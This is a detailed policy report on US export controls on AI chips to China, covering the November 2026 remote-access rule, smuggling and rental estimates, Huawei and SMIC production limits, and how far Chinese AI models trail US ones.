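The government's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created doubt about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the paragraph that contained this requirement, so some exporters could argue that BIS was no longer enforcing either version.

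BIS rejected that reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The guidance explains that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule never covered sales to Chinese-owned companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) adds that the subsidiary's location makes no difference.

The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought but did not settle whether they could rent chips owned by others. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore legally buy H100s and rent all of them to a Beijing company that was not allowed to buy them.

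### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting this kind of rental on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence" and does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

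#### Renting to Chinese companies

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

About 330 Blackwell B200s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4e24 FLOP in three months, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's training compute. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run models for customers or to train small ones, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

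BIS counts "linked" data centres together to keep a developer from avoiding the limit by renting just under it at each of many sites. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share work and data as a single unit. Training one model across several sites would need such links.

The rule restricts cloud computing by controlling the chips, not by classifying cloud computing as an export. BIS can control chips when someone exports them, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or changes their use within a country. A data-centre owner who bought chips for local customers now needs a licence to offer them to a Chinese company above the threshold, because that changes their use.

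The controls also cover a foreign-made server if it contains even one restricted US chip. Export rules often exempt products with only a small share of US parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would mostly hurt operators that need more US chips. BIS will review applications case by case.

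There are two ways around the licence requirement that may prove important:

- **Recommendation systems.** Online shops and social networks can use rented chips to choose what to show people. BIS reasons in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to know what its customer is doing with them.
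- **Chips in the United States.** The rule concerns data centres overseas. It doesn't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips on US soil, since nobody has exported them.

BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

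#### Five countries with a risk of diversion

Exporters also need a licence to send restricted chips to any customer in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent to these countries too likely to end up in China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft or Amazon can keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so a US company that wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from Malaysia still appears to need a licence.

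BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Garekar (2026) reported the next day, in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, that Singapore was studying the rule's effect on its data centres.

#### Repeal of the worldwide rule

The November rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country allocations and the control on model parameters. This removes an unenforced licence requirement for exports to most of the world. BIS restored the narrower 2023 list of countries, so OpenAI's planned data centre in the United Arab Emirates still needs licensed chips. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the replacement rule was pending.

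Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China far more than adding one company to the Entity List. She was referring to the dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

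#### TSMC's Chinese customers

The third part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. A factory can't easily tell what a chip will be used for, and a customer may lie about it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required factories to presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or finer process is a restricted AI chip.

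Factories could overcome this presumption in several ways, such as making chips only for designers that BIS had approved or authorised, or confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Authorised designers are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no Chinese parent, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*. BIS has given them until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)), after which an applicant keeps its authorised status for only 180 days.

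Chinese designers relied on the technical check, which the November rule no longer lets them use. A phone or car chip much slower than an AI chip now counts as an AI chip if a Chinese company designed it and the process is 16 nm or finer. TSMC has told staff to halt such orders unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally offer these customers only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

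A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. TSMC will check its customers' parent companies, main shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Europe, Japan or the United States.

The controls affect many products that have nothing to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars among those at risk. BIS could reduce the damage by licensing these chips quickly, but each design would need its own decision.

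### Bills in Congress

BIS issued all of these rules under powers it already had, so this administration or the next can reverse them as easily as the government reversed the H20 ban. Some members of Congress want to put limits into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last consent needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill.

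The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. License applications for these exports already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate effect would be small. But the president could no longer allow Blackwell sales by changing the review policy, as happened with the H200.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might fail alone has a better chance of passing as part of one.

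### Controls on chipmaking machines

The United States and its allies also restrict the machines used to make chips, because controls on finished chips would matter less if China could make equally good ones. The first US rules, in October 2022, covered equipment for Chinese factories that make certain advanced memory chips or logic chips at 16 nm or finer. They also barred US citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence, which forced some engineers to leave their jobs.

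The United States could not do this alone because ASML is Dutch and several other important suppliers are Japanese. The main measures are:

| Date | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops ASML from shipping EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts machines and staff for advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
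| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Adds more machines and countries |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Extends its licensing to two older DUV models |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds 24 types of tools and three types of software |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

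The ban on EUV machines is the most important of these. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and their best optics have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.3, the formula for the smallest printable feature gives about 43 nm in one exposure. A standard EUV machine can print 13 nm features. DUV machines need repeated exposures to print finer patterns, which is slower and causes more errors. The Dutch limits on DUV machines make that method harder to expand, although China bought many of them before the limits took effect.

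The United States can use its foreign direct product rule to restrict foreign-made chipmaking machines, as it does with chips, but it has preferred to let allies write their own rules. In 2024 BIS placed worldwide controls on some advanced chipmaking tools but created an exception for countries with equivalent controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. The December 2024 rule also exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new limits on foreign-made machines. A Dutch or Japanese company then deals only with its own government, but any difference between the national rules leaves a gap in the controls.

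### China's countermeasures

China's strongest response has been to restrict mineral exports, because it refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths. Chipmakers use gallium in some radio and power chips, and chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it extended licence requirements to seven rare earths, mainly in response to US tariffs.

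In October 2025, China announced its most far-reaching controls, which copied the US practice of regulating companies abroad. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or $10,000 of a $10 million machine. Chinese officials would have decided case by case on licences for uses in logic chips of 14 nm or finer.

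China's October rules followed a US measure in September that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments eased restrictions for a year. China suspended its October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium. BIS suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, or later if it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The exchange gave China evidence that mineral controls can win concessions on technology.

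China has also put pressure on US chip companies. It barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips in 2023, and in September 2025 its market regulator found that Nvidia had broken competition law. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 partly to increase demand for Chinese chips. A government that wants its companies to stop depending on Nvidia has less to lose from a US ban and less reason to make concessions to get it lifted.

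China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures again on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)).

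## How many AI chips does China have, and where do they come from?

China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies rented over a third of China's share abroad. About half of the compute inside China came from Chinese-made chips, and about a quarter each came from legal imports and smuggling. China's share has probably fallen in 2026, because Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep pace with Nvidia.

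### Counting China's compute

The 2.8 million figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up separate estimates for each source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
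| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range is probably narrower. The count covers chips sold, including any that have since failed.

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the second method involves more guesswork, and its author concedes that both results could be wrong.

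Two other figures are close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. A tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million. A reader of the ChinaTalk article also pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s.

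### Legal purchases

Nvidia's H20 accounts for most of the foreign chips China bought legally but only about half of their computing power. The numbers below are from ChinaTalk and are based largely on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

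H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for running models. By memory bandwidth, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s.

The faster H200 has added little to China's supply so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since the US government agreed to allow sales in December 2025. That is about half of the 75,000 that US licences reportedly let each customer buy, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

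US conditions on the sales may explain part of the shortfall, but Chinese policy probably matters too, because Chinese officials have the same reason to discourage purchases of the H200 as they had with the H20. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

### Smuggling

#### Prosecutions

The largest smuggling case concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Grunewald writes that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, OBON, and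 that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred.

Other cases are smaller. Quartz (2026) lists one over the alleged export of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company, of running a smuggling operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 H100s. He has pleaded not guilty. Reporters also found a student who had brought in six A100s.

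#### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

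The allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The hardest input to estimate is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. If 200,000 of those chips arrived, the total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at a 10% rate.

The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them:

smuggled chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips that pass through dealers

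For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents under the first method and 700,000 under the second. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulations to get its final estimate.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure to get its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. These estimates can change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because of news of the Super Micro case.

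Trade statistics are a separate way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling can cause such a gap because a smuggler may declare a false destination when the goods leave but has less need to lie when they arrive.

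*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds signs of much larger flows in 2026, worth at least $11 billion. Some of that trade is in ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the average server arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000, a price that only AI servers reach. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined.

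Nanos and colleagues also say that restricted Nvidia chips needing over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That much power could run about 880,000 H100s with their supporting equipment, or more H100-equivalents if many are Blackwells. The authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the detailed data behind this figure, so outsiders can't easily check it.

#### Huang's testimony

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He did not say how many. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number smuggled the most important thing the hearing could have established, and calls Huang's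 answers evasive.

Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This could be true even if smuggling is widespread, because many chips pass through server makers and resellers after Nvidia sells them. The testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens but does not help in choosing between high and low estimates.

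The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about Chinese developers who remotely use US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how renting works and how it can be hard to tell from smuggling. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

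McGuire reports that Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres. Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, which helped Megaspeed borrow billions of dollars for chips.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. US officials suspect that some of the missing chips went to China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

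Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, so a chip designer may not cut off a company's supply by refusing to sell to it.

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad vary widely. ChinaTalk estimates about a million H100-equivalents, using a simulation based on known projects. The largest of these is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King sets a lower bound of 670,000 from reported deals. She gets an upper bound of about 9 million by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracting those that aren't for rent or that US developers already use. She thinks the true number is near the bottom of this range.

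The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects it does. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the developer can be thousands of kilometres away. China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

The new US licence requirement for large rentals may soon shrink this supply. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

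### How SMIC makes advanced chips

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba's chip division is next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make its logic dies. SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. A single DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from one line to the next. The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart. A factory can close this gap by using each printed line as a mould for two thinner ones:

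1. The machine prints temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the lines and leaves the film, which now forms two thin walls for every original line. The walls are 40 nm apart.
4. It etches this pattern into the material below and uses further exposures to cut away the parts that the design doesn't need.

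Transistor fins are closer together, at about 30 nm. The factory makes them by printing lines 120 nm apart and then doubling the number of lines twice. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines too, but moved to EUV for later generations.

The extra passes lower the yield. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers, and each pass leaves 99% of dies undamaged. Then 90% of dies survive one pass per layer, but only 74% survive three. The extra work also slows production. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of work on the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for chips made on similar TSMC nodes.

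Defects do the most damage to large dies. If they are spread evenly at random across the wafer:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. The table uses the same defect rate for larger dies and excludes waste at the edge of the wafer.

| Die | Area | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
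|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 360 |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | About 400 mm² | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | About 665 mm² | 18% | 19 |

This probably explains why Huawei gave the new Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C. At this defect rate, the smaller dies would give SMIC about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. Neither company publishes its yields, so the real figures may be quite different.

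SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

#### Dies from TSMC

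Many of Huawei's earlier chips contained dies made by TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through the company Sophgo. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Huawei would use up its stock of TSMC dies within nine months. Output in 2024 and 2025 was therefore a poor guide to what China could make by itself.

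### Why memory may be the tighter limit

SMIC probably has enough capacity to replace the TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Making 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,000 wafers a month at 62 working dies per wafer, or about 12,000 at a third of that yield. Phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips compete for the same wafers, but logic dies would become Huawei's main problem only if it lost most of SMIC's capacity.

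HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. An Ascend 910C needs eight of them, so the stockpile was enough for at most about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

The main Chinese replacement is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, whose HBM is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. An HBM wafer takes about five months to end up in finished AI chips, which means much of the 2026 increase won't add to AI chip production until 2027.

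Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how little of it uses Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and describes them as highly speculative. WireScreen, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that one alleged method is to attach HBM to a cheap logic die with weak solder, ship the result as a finished chip and remove the memory in China.

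Huawei can use slower memory in the 950PR because it designed the chip for reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Writing the answer needs much more memory bandwidth, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT.

### Huawei's chips and clusters compared with Nvidia's

The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, although Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. The gap with Nvidia's B300 is larger:

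| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75× |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 288 | 2× |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2× |
| Price | About $20,000 (assumed) | About $40,000 | |

At these prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, while the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic. The Ascend is therefore more competitive for running models than for training them.

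Huawei makes up part of the gap by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while one of Nvidia's racks has 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could perform about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s, but drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia rack. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. A company with plenty of cheap power might accept this, but it would also have to buy five times as many chips.

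Huawei's next system will link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper, it would match about 17 racks of B300s at 4-bit arithmetic. But its chips, unlike those in the CloudMatrix 384 or an Nvidia rack, can't all exchange data at full speed. Data moving between distant chips uses shared links that can become congested, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

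China's data centres remain small by US standards. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That 7% would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents.

### Production in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

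An earlier forecast was lower. People familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg in 2025 that the company would make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for about 600,000 910Cs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. The difference from Epoch AI's forecast is almost equal to the 750,000 950PRs that don't need HBM, so the two forecasts may differ mainly on how many chips Huawei can make with slower memory.

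For 2027, analysts disagree about whether Huawei can replace its foreign HBM. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output stays at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. According to WireScreen, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates Huawei's output at about 2% of Nvidia's for 2025–2027 combined. Epoch AI's 1% leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which could account for much of the difference. If Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM runs out and smuggling doesn't grow, it could produce less compute in 2027 than in 2026, even though SMIC will have more capacity.

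Other Chinese designers will add little to China's supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. If those chips match the average speed of its earlier ones, together they would equal only about 130,000 H100s.

By a rough estimate, about 5% of the world's new compute in 2026 would end up inside China, half of its average share since 2022. The world is on course to buy about 33 million H100-equivalents that year. China's part is about 1.7 million, the sum of Huawei's output, Cambricon's target, 40,000 H200s and the 620,000 H100-equivalents that $11 billion of smuggled servers might contain.

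## Have the export controls slowed Chinese AI?

The export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody can say by how much. On most broad measures, the best Chinese models in the first half of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best US ones, although Chinese developers had far less computing power. Several Chinese companies now say openly that a lack of chips is delaying their models. Supporters of the controls want to tighten them while the US lead in chips lasts. Opponents think the controls push China to build its own chip industry.

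### What would count as evidence

Researchers can measure how far Chinese AI trails American AI today, but not how far it would trail without the export controls. The effect of the controls is the difference between the two. A steady gap of seven months could mean that the controls have had no effect, or that they have kept Chinese developers from catching up.

Several other factors make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and foreign HBM until December 2024, and they could rent restricted chips abroad in bulk until November 2026, so results so far mostly reflect loose controls. Chips are also scarce worldwide, and Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20.

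Better evidence that the export controls have slowed Chinese AI would be that Chinese companies with the money to buy chips still can't get them, delay models as a result, and train with much less compute than their US rivals. If they left good chips idle or matched US training runs, that would be evidence against a slowdown caused by the controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Some organisations measure the gap in time, by working out how long ago a US model reached the best Chinese model's level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for hacking skills. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap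 for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026.

Other sources compare scores as percentages. Business Today (2026) quotes a figure from Stanford's AI Index, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* quotes one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
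| UK AISI, hacking skills | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, hacking skills | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

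The UK AISI rows compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Both open models that AISI tested in 2026 were Chinese.

The percentages are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a rating system gives the best US model 1,500 points and the best Chinese model 1,460. The gap is 2.7%, and if the system uses the same scale as chess ratings, the US model would win about 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often the US model wins.

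CAISI and Epoch AI use a method from exam design, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. CAISI's version is:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving hard tasks. But the method reduces each model to one number, which hides how the gap between two models varies by task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest, close to the 100% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

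How far V4 Pro appears to trail US models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, it was about as good as US models two months older. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on them. But outsiders can't check the private tests, and CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls.

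Measurement error can also change the estimated gap between Chinese and US models by months. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 142 to 148. A score of 142 would put it about level with a US model from February 2025, while 148 would put it above Grok 4, which also came out in July.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of web-design tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, with a best guess of six, and thought the benchmarks overstated the model's abilities.

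Official hacking tests support the lower opinion of K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control, while the best US models did so about 20 times. The two institutes ran only a few tests, and a model can be weaker at hacking than at other work.

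Release dates may make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April and restricted who could use it. scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since K3 came out.

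### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

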